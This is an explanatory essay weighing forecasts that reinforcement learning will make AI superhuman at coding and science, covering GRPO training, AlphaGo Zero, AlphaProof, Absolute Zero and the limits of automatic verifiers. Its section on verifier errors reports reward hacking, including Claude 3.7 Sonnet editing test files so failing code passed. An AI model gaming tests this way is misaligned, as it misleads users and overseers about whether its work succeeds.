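# Will reinforcement learning take AI beyond human ability in coding and scientific reasoning within a few years? The forecasts and the evidence

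## The forecasts, and how reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of human writing, which they call pre-training, and then train it further to make it useful. Since late 2024 they have relied heavily on one kind of further training, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program can set the score, by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests on code, developers call the method RL with verifiable rewards and the program a verifier. A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to write out long workings before it answers.

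Benjamin Todd (2025) wrote in *Teaching AI to reason*, an essay dated 13 February, that reinforcement learning "isn't limited by data" and so could take AI past human ability in coding and scientific reasoning within two years. Todd, who co-founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, was writing for a general audience, and this headline claim is imprecise. Later in the essay, he made four predictions that can be checked, and he hedged them differently.

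| Prediction | How strongly Todd put it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents with beyond-human ability on coding tasks of several hours | "quite likely" | February 2027 |
| Answers to researcher-level mathematics and science questions | "quite likely", in the same sentence | February 2027 |
| First solutions to problems that had defeated people | "may" | None of its own; the context suggests the same two years |
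| AI engineering better than human experts' over 8 or 16 hours | "could easily", if the trend continued | February 2027 |

He gave no probability for any of these predictions. He covered the coding agents and the researcher-level answers with one hedge in the same sentence, so strictly he called it quite likely that both would arrive, which is a stronger claim than calling each one likely separately. He also didn't specify which humans "beyond-human" refers to or what success rate he had in mind, and "several-hour" presumably means the time a skilled person would need.

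The prediction about AI engineering rests on firmer evidence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had built a set of AI research-engineering problems. Todd reported that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet already beat human experts on these problems when given two hours, but that the experts did better with four hours or more. He said that getting from 2 hours to 8 or 16 would take a stronger starting model, up to about 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps). He thought general AI, able to do most knowledge work better than most people, would probably take longer than two years, and that company leaders' shorter estimates at the time were probably too optimistic.

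Two weeks later, on 28 February, Matthew Barnett published a narrower and more exact forecast with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. He gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be able to prove arbitrary mathematical theorems on its own better than top human mathematicians. In his test, the AI has 30 days to find a correct proof or disproof of an arbitrary mathematical statement. It passes if its average accuracy is higher than any individual human mathematician could have achieved in the same time.

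Even this test is open to dispute, because there is no agreed way to choose an "arbitrary" statement. It is also easier in one respect than the phrase "top human mathematicians" suggests. A number theorist given a random statement from algebraic topology will usually make no progress on it in a month, so a machine about equally good in every branch could beat every individual on average and still lose to the right specialist in many branches.

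Barnett expected the method to work best on what he called "pure reasoning tasks". For these tasks, the pre-training data contains plenty of relevant information, and a program can easily check solutions, whether by running unit tests (small automatic checks on code) or by asking another language model that judges quality reliably. Because a language model can do the checking, the category includes legal writing, theoretical research and financial modelling, all of which he thought reasoning models might greatly improve. Which tasks qualify therefore depends partly on how good the judging models are.

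He thought most economically valuable work lies outside that boundary. His example was video editing. Manuals explain the software, but no text captures what makes a cut look right, and learning this by trial and error requires human opinions, which are slow and expensive to collect. He therefore predicted that reliable computer-control agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen as an office worker does, would arrive significantly later than strong reasoning models.

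The two forecasters disagree about AI research. Todd saw it as close to ideal for reinforcement learning, since it happens entirely on computers, has measurable outcomes, and is limited mostly by software engineering. Barnett thought that a significant fraction of it needs feedback from experiments and so is not pure reasoning, and he did not expect AI to automate the process end to end within the next few years. Both could be right, because a model might outperform experts on a 16-hour engineering problem that someone has set for it and still be unable to run a research programme.

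Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), thought it realistic that within 0 to 3 years reasoning models would be superhuman in code, mathematics and other domains where answers can be checked automatically. The policy researcher Helen Toner quoted him in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* as an example of a view common among machine-learning researchers.

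### From imitating text to earning a score

Training a model to reason starts with a base model, which pre-training produces. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and then turned it into reasoning models. Pre-training is a form of imitation. Toner points out that it pushes a model to recreate patterns in text written mostly by people, so the model naturally converges on something like human-level performance.

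A base model is hard to use because it continues text and has no particular tendency to be helpful. To fix this, developers ask people to compare or rate the model's outputs, train a second network (a reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the main model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This is already reinforcement learning, but the score is only an estimate of what people prefer. If training goes on long enough, it leads to reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Guo and colleagues found that as the score from their helpfulness reward model kept rising, the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

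RL with verifiable rewards replaces the estimate with a rule. For mathematics, DeepSeek's checker compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming contests, it ran the code against test cases. The team added a small set of formatting rules and did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks, because of reward hacking. They also left mathematical proofs out of the training set, since a program cannot easily tell whether a proof in ordinary prose is correct. Barnett's forecast is about proofs, so it depends instead on proof assistants, which are programs that check arguments written in a formal language.

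The method needs answers that are easy to check, and not all definite answers are. Toner gives the example of chemical synthesis, where a proposed reaction pathway either works or doesn't, but someone has to test it in a laboratory to find out. A task can also be easy to check without having a single right answer, such as writing a poem that satisfies a list of constraints.

### One problem, sixteen attempts

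Guo and colleagues print a sample problem that shows how the scoring works. Positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ add up to 17, and $S_n$ is the smallest value that the sum of the terms $\sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$, for $k$ from 1 to $n$, can take. The task is to find the only $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number. A good solution shows that $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, calls that whole number $m$, factors $289 = (m - n^2)(m + n^2)$, and arrives at $n = 12$. The verifier checks only whether the final answer is 12, not the steps that led to it.

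During training DeepSeek's model wrote 16 separate attempts at each problem. They differ because the software picks each token partly at random. Suppose that here four attempts end in 12 and twelve end in something else. The four get a reward of 1, the others 0. The training program then works out for each attempt $i$ a quantity called the group-relative advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

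$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the model to make the tokens of the four correct attempts more probable and those of the twelve wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. To keep an update from going too far, it limits how much a shift in an attempt's probability can count and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. The program then repeats this step with the next batch of problems. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model for 10,400 such steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

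Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a large weight. If only one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure has −0.26. If 15 are right, the one failure gets −3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one problem equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the correct attempts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The standard deviation is largest when the attempts split evenly between right and wrong, and zero when they all agree.

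Their formula for the chance of such an uninformative group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem and $G$ is the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time yields nothing in 44% of groups, and one that it solves 1% of the time yields nothing in 85%. Some later training recipes, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. That avoids wasted updates, but it doesn't help with problems the model never solves. The base model has to solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can work. This fits Todd's explanation that earlier efforts failed because individual steps of reasoning were so unreliable that long chains almost never reached a correct answer, which left nothing to reinforce.

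The method also assigns credit crudely. It reinforces a correct guess of 12 as strongly as a clean derivation, and if a sound derivation has an error in its last line, it treats every token as part of a failure. The method works because sound steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and that difference accumulates over millions of attempts.

Using a group of attempts reduces the computation needed for training. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses a second network about as large as the model itself to predict how much reward an unfinished attempt will earn. Guo and colleagues note that such predictions are especially hard for long chains of reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, which replaces these predictions by comparing each attempt's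 reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same question.

### Why longer workings help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. It can't work through a problem with thirty dependent steps in one token, but it may be able to over several thousand, because it can write down an intermediate result, use it later, check it, and start again if the check fails. This text is called the chain of thought. Asking an older model for a longer chain of thought helped little. Barnett observes that the returns diminished sharply for the original GPT-4.

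Reinforcement learning (RL) can lengthen a model's reasoning even when no one rewards length. Attempts in which the model catches its own mistakes are more likely to end in the right answer, so training reinforces this checking, which makes attempts longer. DeepSeek tested the idea on R1-Zero, a model trained with RL directly after pre-training, with no worked examples in between. Guo and colleagues report that its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when they chose each answer by a vote across 16 attempts. Reflective words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent.

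The authors emphasize that the word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common after about step 8,000. They read this as a new reasoning habit that emerged by itself. They may be right, but at step 8,200 they also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they credit that change with a jump in both accuracy and length. Some of the increase in "wait" may also be due to the longer limit.

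Once a model can reason at length, its owner can get better answers after training has ended by letting it reason for longer, or by running many attempts and choosing among them. Todd described OpenAI's results for o1 as linear gains in accuracy from up to 100 times more thinking, but the graph has a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation.

### o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1

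OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. Todd's main evidence came from GPQA, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and outsiders cannot, even with a search engine. In mid-2023, GPT-4 had done barely better than guessing, but o1 got about 70%, roughly the same as the experts.

Three months later OpenAI announced o3. According to Todd, it scored above the experts on GPQA, ranked among the world's top 200 competitive programmers, and scored 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. The best earlier model had scored 2% in Epoch AI's testing. The 25% figure was OpenAI's own, and OpenAI had been involved in creating the benchmark. o3 also scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for language models, though Toner notes that the model had 1,024 attempts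 at each puzzle and that OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among them. This rapid improvement explains a good part of the forecasters' confidence.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and, unlike OpenAI, described how it had trained the model. Guo and colleagues report that R1 matched o1 on the AIME (79.8% against 79.2%) and came close on GPQA (71.5% against 75.7%). DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero with RL alone, but it trained R1 in four stages. It first trained the model to imitate several thousand cleaned-up chains of thought, some of which human annotators had reworked. It then applied RL, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with a second round of RL that added scores for helpfulness and safety. With the extra stages, the model wrote readable output and followed instructions much better, but R1-Zero had scored higher on GPQA, at 75.8%.

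The low cost of training R1 impressed people as much as its scores did. Both forecasters worked from an estimate of about $1 million for R1's RL stage, and Todd reasoned that the leading companies could spend $1 billion on that stage, partly because the models now generated their own training data. Guo and colleagues give a lower figure of $294,000 for R1-Zero, R1 and the training examples together. They assume a rent of $2 an hour for each chip and exclude the cost of the base model. By December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had called RL with verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) excerpted.

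R1 was weaker evidence for the coding forecast than for the mathematical one. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real faults in public software projects, R1 solved 49.2% of tasks, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built from the same base, solved 42.0%. On the AIME, they scored 79.8% and 39.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in coding to having done little training on software tasks, because attempts took so long to evaluate. Todd based his confidence about coding more on o3, which he judged about as good as a professional engineer on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tasks usually take a person less than an hour, so the forecast for "several-hour" work was an extrapolation.

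### Four standards of "beyond human"

Whether these forecasts come true depends heavily on which people the AI has to beat. The lowest standard of interest is the typical professional, but published comparisons often use a lower one. When Guo and colleagues say that R1 surpassed human performance on the AIME, they mean that it beat the average score of the contestants, who are high-school students. They also say that R1 beat 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces, which is a higher standard, although the participants include many amateurs. On GPQA, people at doctoral level who could use the web scored higher than R1.

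A stricter standard is the ability of the best individual. Barnett uses this standard in his theorem forecast and compares it to the one DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo faced in its match with Lee Sedol. Todd's coding prediction could mean either the typical professional or the best one, and AI might reach those two levels years apart.

Neither Barnett nor Todd compared AI with a team of experts who have time and tools, though such teams produce most serious software and most science. Barnett's mathematician has a month but no colleagues, and the experts in Todd's comparison have 8 or 16 hours. An AI that beats every individual under a time limit could still do worse than five specialists who have a year and a laboratory and can criticize one another's work.

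Todd's "may" prediction requires results that no person had reached. This standard is partly independent of the other three. A program that tries millions of candidates and has a reliable verifier can find something new in a narrow area of mathematics while being useless for a mathematician's ordinary work, and a model could outperform most professional programmers for years without producing anything that people had tried and failed to do.

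## The argument that automatically checked practice can replace human data

Todd's claim that reinforcement learning "isn't limited by data" compresses a longer argument, most of which Barnett shares. Written out, it has four premises:

- A verifier can give a model a useful training signal even if nobody has written a solution for it to copy.
- The model's correct attempts can serve as training data for a better model, which can then solve harder problems.
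- Developers can repeat this cycle with far more computation than they have used so far.
- Programs can check coding and much of science in this way.

If all four hold, the quality of human solutions no longer limits progress in those fields, and there is no obvious reason for AI to stop improving near the level of the people who wrote them. The argument doesn't establish when AI would pass that level. Todd's two-year forecast also depended on whether companies could increase RL spending very quickly.

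"Data" here can mean pre-training text, worked solutions, the problems themselves, or the answer keys and tests that a verifier needs. RL with verifiable rewards clearly reduces the need for worked solutions, and most of the disagreement is about the other three.

### Learning Go without human games

The best evidence that a system can pass human level without copying anyone comes from the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind gave the rules but no human games. It started from a neural network with random weights, so its first moves were random. It learned by playing against itself.

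For each position the network produces a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and arrives at a new set of move probabilities that is usually better than the network's own. The program plays on from there until the game ends and the rules decide the winner. Training then reduces the following loss for each position, plus a small penalty on large weights:

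$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $z$ is the actual result (+1 or −1), $v$ is the network's estimate of it, $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's. The network therefore learns to predict the winner and to choose, without searching, the moves that a search would have found. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the next round of training better moves to learn from.

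After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of strong human players. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program defeated it within a day. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but also used human games and some hand-designed inputs. In Go, then, human data seems to have helped early in training but later limited how strong the program became.

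That shows the premise about verifiers holds for Go, but Go is unusually favourable. Its rules are complete, so a computer can simulate a game exactly, whereas in much of science researchers are still trying to find out the rules. Every game also ends with a definite score that takes almost no computation to work out. Most importantly, self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength. One side wins each game, so even two players making random moves produce plenty of wins to learn from. A chemist or a programmer has no such opponent, and a beginner who attempts a hard problem in either field may fail every time.

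### One million problems become 80 million

DeepMind later adapted the method to mathematics in AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system writes proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. AlphaProof is given what remains to be proved and issues a short command, called a tactic, that moves the proof forward. It loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs.

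Unlike a board game, mathematics has no starting position from which every other position follows, so AlphaProof could not generate its practice by playing itself and needed a large stock of problems. The team trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and it turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because the system could still try to prove or disprove a statement that differed from the original problem.

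AlphaProof learned from human solutions before it began to practise. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs. The main RL stage came after that and used about 80,000 chip-days of computation. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. The system then proved three of the five problems outside geometry, spending two to three days on each. It failed on the other two, both in combinatorics.

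When the trained AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem, Hubert and colleagues had a model write many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained AlphaProof on those before it tried the original again. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past Olympiad problems with 12 chip-hours of search per problem, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this extra training per problem. The gain of about 15 percentage points took about 1,000 times as much computation, but it is fairly direct evidence that a system's successes on easier problems can help it solve harder ones. Competition problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, but research mathematics also requires inventing new ones, and the team does not claim that the same approach will work there.

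### Models that set their own problems

AlphaProof still depended on a million problems that people had written. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove that dependence too. In their method, one language model proposes and solves programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter checks the results.

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list. The model may have to predict the output for a given list, find a list for which the output is 7, or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter can check an answer of any of these kinds by running code. For proposing a puzzle, the model earns

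$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the share of its own attempts that solve the puzzle. A puzzle that it solves one time in eight earns 0.875, one that it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This keeps the practice difficult but possible, roughly as an equal opponent does in Go.

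The team started from small models in Alibaba's Qwen family and gave them a single trivial program as an example. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter version specialized for code rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although its training contained no mathematics problems. Larger models gained more, with the combined average rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

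Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-parameter model beat earlier ones trained on human-curated problems by 1.8 points. But their model started from the code version of Qwen, while the strongest earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the general version. From the general version, their method scored about 46.8, compared with 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. On a Llama model, their method gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated problems. In these tests, training on problems the model set itself worked almost as well as training on human ones, which is impressive, but all the models were small and far below the frontier. The best of them scored 20% on the 2024 AIME, where R1 had scored 79.8%.

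The "zero" in the name also refers only to what happened after pre-training. Of the systems so far, only AlphaGo Zero learned without any human text:

| System | Human text in pre-training | Human solutions afterwards | Where the practice came from | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | None | Games against itself | Rules of Go |
| AlphaProof | Code and mathematics | About 300,000 proof steps | 1 million human problems, translated by a model | Lean |
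| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens | None | Collected problems | Answer keys and code tests |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen's or Llama's pre-training | None | The model itself | Python |

### Turning correct attempts into data

In Todd's example of the cycle, a developer asks o1 to solve 100,000 mathematics problems, keeps only the correct solutions, and trains the next model on them. Barnett makes the same point in his forecast for Epoch AI. He suggests that xAI had already done something like this, because the non-reasoning version of its Grok-3 model did surprisingly well on the AIME. That is only an inference from a test score, but DeepSeek used selected model outputs to train R1, which shows that at least one round of the cycle is practical.

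A verifier helps keep a model trained on its own output from reinforcing its own mistakes. It adds information the model didn't have, namely which of its attempts were right, so the selected solutions are better on average than what the model would normally write. But a verifier that checks only final answers, unlike Lean, also lets lucky guesses into the new training data.

Another limit is that the selected solutions all come from problems the model can already solve sometimes. Training on them helps with harder problems only if those problems need similar methods, or if enough problems of intermediate difficulty connect the two. AlphaProof's variants served as those intermediate problems for some Olympiad problems. For an open research problem, researchers may not know which easier problems would help the model solve it.

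### Problems the model almost never solves

The difficulty is easy to put into numbers. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model succeeds on 1 in 20 attempts at a problem, a group of 16 attempts has about a 56% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If it succeeds on 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 0.16%, so only about one group in 625 gives the model anything to learn from. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model then writes about 100 million tokens for each success, and the developer pays for all of them, including the failed attempts.

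Stronger base models help a great deal with this. If a solution needs 30 steps and the model has an independent 74% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in 8,400 attempts, and training hardly gets started. If a better base model gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in 24 attempts. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and a reasoning model can catch some of them. But a moderate improvement in pre-training could make RL suddenly start to work in this way, which is roughly what Todd thought had happened.

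But the better base model got its higher success rate from human text, so the claim that RL isn't limited by data is at best true of the later training stage. This reply also doesn't settle whether RL then adds new ability or makes the model use its existing ability more reliably. Controlled training experiments are needed to answer that.

Another remedy is a curriculum, in which a developer starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones as the success rate rises. The reward in *Absolute Zero* automates this, but it can't skip to much harder problems. If the model solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts, a handful of trial attempts will almost always give an estimated success rate of zero, and the model gets no reward for proposing the puzzle.

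Developers can also give partial credit, for example for passing 7 of 10 tests or for each sound step in a derivation. In their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) attribute the difficulty of telling which steps deserve credit to the lack of any score before the final answer, and they describe step-by-step scores as more frequent feedback. But when the steps are written in ordinary prose, another language model usually has to judge them, and it also makes mistakes. With tests, a program that ignores the hard cases can earn most of the credit and still be useless.

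### At most one bit per attempt

A related objection is that RL gives a model little information per attempt, even when the model succeeds often. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, makes this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pre-training, a model learns the correct next token after every prediction. Ord estimates that this provides about 3 bits of new information per token for most of training. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model receives at most one bit after writing the whole attempt.

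The exact amount for an attempt with success probability $p$ is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit of information when the chance of success, $p$, is one half, about 0.29 bits when it is 1 in 20, and about 0.0015 bits when it is 1 in 10,000. The exploration problem is therefore the extreme case of the problem Ord describes. For reasoning models of o1's generation, Ord assumes that each attempt takes at least 10,000 tokens, so training yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt needs around a million tokens, which raises the ratio into the millions.

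DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning. Each was scored right or wrong, so the scores carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training carried about 5.5 terabytes. Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during reinforcement learning.

That rise points to the best answer to Ord, which is that some bits are more useful than others. He partly makes this point himself. Much of what a model learns in pre-training, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of little use to anyone, while whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. He also stresses that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. So his argument doesn't mean that RL will fail, and RL had plainly been working for a year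 when he wrote.

This answer weakens the case for the forecasts in one respect. So few bits can probably improve a model this much because they steer knowledge it mostly has already. Where people have not yet worked out the methods, the model has less relevant knowledge and would have to learn more from the scores themselves. AlphaGo Zero did learn new methods, including opening sequences that professionals had not known, but it didn't have to rely on one bit per game. Its search gave it a full set of improved move probabilities to learn from at every position, and the training that DeepSeek used for R1 has no equivalent.

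The length of the attempts matters more for the forecasts than the size of the ratio. A fixed disadvantage of 30,000 to 1 would make RL expensive, but it wouldn't make its returns diminish. However, the ratio gets worse as tasks get longer, and Todd's predictions are about tasks of several hours. Partial credit would help, although Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it per attempt. Ord's separate essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates how much computation further gains would take, using data that Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls thin.

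To reconcile the theory with RL's success, Ord guesses that RL teaches narrow skills very deeply. DeepMind's Go agents were superhuman at Go but couldn't have played noughts and crosses. Ord expects reasoning models to improve mainly on the subjects their developers choose, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger GPT model. If he is right, the coding forecast is fairly safe, because companies choose to train models on coding, but the science forecast is less safe. The 15-point gain in mathematics that Zhao and colleagues got from training on programming puzzles is some evidence against his view, though mathematics and programming are closely related.

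### People still build the practice grounds

Repeating the cycle with 1,000 times the computation also requires many more problems, or at least more varied ones, and environments in which the model can attempt them. An environment is the software in which a model acts and receives its score. It can be little more than an answer key for a mathematics problem, but for a software task it includes a working copy of the project, the tools an engineer would use, and tests that check whether the fault is fixed.

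In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis in June 2025, Patel and AJ describe why environments are hard to build in large numbers. An environment has to respond quickly so that expensive chips don't sit idle, and it has to survive crashes during attempts that may last hours. It also has to stop the model from exhausting the machine's memory or getting out onto the network. When a model is being trained to use a web browser, anti-bot checks on real websites also interrupt attempts unpredictably.

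Preparing the problems also takes skilled work. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for one stage of reasoning training, but each problem had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still solvable, and the set had to cover many subfields. Finding them took a great deal of filtering and computation, and a later stage covered more than 20 domains. Patel and AJ report that AI companies were recruiting people with doctorates to write problems hard enough for the models, and the scoring guides, or rubrics, that judging models use. Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake had built large businesses on this recruiting.

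Automatically checked practice therefore still needs human labour, but the same labour produces more training. A model can attempt a human-written problem thousands of times, whereas a worked solution gives it only one example to imitate. AlphaProof's translator produced about 80 formal statements from each human problem. The human work still grows with each new domain, and Patel and AJ expected companies eventually to train on hundreds of domains. This favours the coding forecast, because software is a single large domain with many existing projects and tests, while scientific reasoning covers many domains, most of which have nothing comparable.

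Models could take over more of this work. They can already write problems and judge answers, and Pan and colleagues note that feedback from AI models greatly reduces the cost of human annotation. But model judges tend to prefer their own outputs and to be swayed by the order of the answers. Automated problem-writing is most reliable when a code interpreter can work out the right answer by itself, as in *Absolute Zero*, but such problems cover only a small part of what companies want models to learn.

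### How much of coding and science a program can check

Tests can show that a program gives the right output for the inputs someone thought to try, but they are weak evidence of whether other engineers will be able to understand the code or change it next year. Patel and AJ observe that heavy use of unit tests pushes models towards passing tests, which isn't the same as writing good code. The premise therefore holds for the large part of programming that has a clear specification, but is doubtful for the rest of a software engineer's job.

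Scientific problems vary more in how easily a computer can check the answers. Formal mathematics is the ideal case, and some engineering problems come close because a computer can calculate how good a design is. Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the components of a chip, learned from a score that combined wire length, congestion and density. It shortened the wiring in one of Google's own AI chips by 6.2%. Even in this case, engineers had to run extensive experiments to decide how much each quantity should count.

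Laboratory and field sciences are much further away. In his Epoch AI forecast, Barnett illustrates slow feedback with a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where each attempt can take several minutes. Many experiments take weeks, which would make even R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts infeasible. A model could still practise on science questions with known answers, which should make it better at exam-style questions. That is enough for Todd's prediction about researcher-level questions, if those questions have settled answers. But this practice would not let RL score a new hypothesis before someone has tested it.

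Some work falls between these cases because a knowledgeable reader can judge it without an experiment. Developers use a language model to grade such work against a rubric. OpenAI trained its Deep Research agent on a mixture of these tasks and tasks with definite answers. It also had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and similar rubrics could work equally well in training. Grading by rubric extends the method well beyond mathematics and code. But the checking is then only as good as the model that does the grading, and as the model being trained improves, it gets better at finding the grader's mistakes.

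### When the verifier is wrong

RL makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not the developer wanted it. Suppose four of a model's 16 attempts at a programming task pass the tests, two because they fix the fault and two because they exploit a gap in the tests. All four receive the same advantage of +1.73, so training reinforces both behaviours equally.

On hard problems, exploits make up a larger share of rewarded attempts. If a model can solve a task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and find an exploit once in 100, about 99% of its rewarded attempts are exploits. More computation then mainly makes the model better at cheating. Reward hacking is therefore most dangerous at the edge of the model's ability, where training has to work for the forecasts to come true.

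The best-known case from 2025 is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An outside evaluator found that when the model's code failed its tests, the model sometimes edited the test file so that they all passed. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic had noticed the problem and partly corrected it before release. This behavior in the finished model strongly suggests that training had rewarded such edits, or at least had not penalized them enough, but it isn't a direct observation of the habit forming. In DeepSeek's case, the helpfulness score rose and Codeforces performance fell during training itself, but the faulty verifier was a learned judge, the kind that training outside mathematics and code often has to use.

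Developers can repair verifiers. For Claude 4, Anthropic improved its environments, made the scoring clearer and monitored training for exploits, and reward hacking fell significantly. But engineers often learn of a loophole only after a model has found it, and each new environment can bring new loopholes. Pan and colleagues call reward hacking a pervasive failure mode across the methods they survey. Reward hacking can also distort evaluations, because a model that games the tests looks more capable than it is.

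Even Lean needed a safeguard, because its placeholder "sorry" lets a mathematician leave a gap in an unfinished proof. Hubert and colleagues had to make their software reject any tactic that used it. The remaining weak point is the translation of problems into Lean. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original problem meant.

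## Training experiments: new ability, or more reliable use of old ability?

When reinforcement learning doubles a model's score on a set of problems, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may now solve almost every time problems that it used to solve only occasionally. The difference matters for the forecasts because, if training only makes occasional successes dependable, its gains should run out once the model always solves the problems it could sometimes solve before. Further progress would then require a better base model.

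Researchers try to separate these explanations by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@1,024 is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a base model succeeds 5% of the time on each of ten problems. After RL, it succeeds 90% of the time on six of them and never on the other four. RL has raised its pass@1 from 5% to 54%. But if both models get repeated attempts at each problem, the base model should overtake the trained one at 18 attempts. With 64 attempts, the base model should solve $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%, of the problems, while the trained model still solves only 60%.

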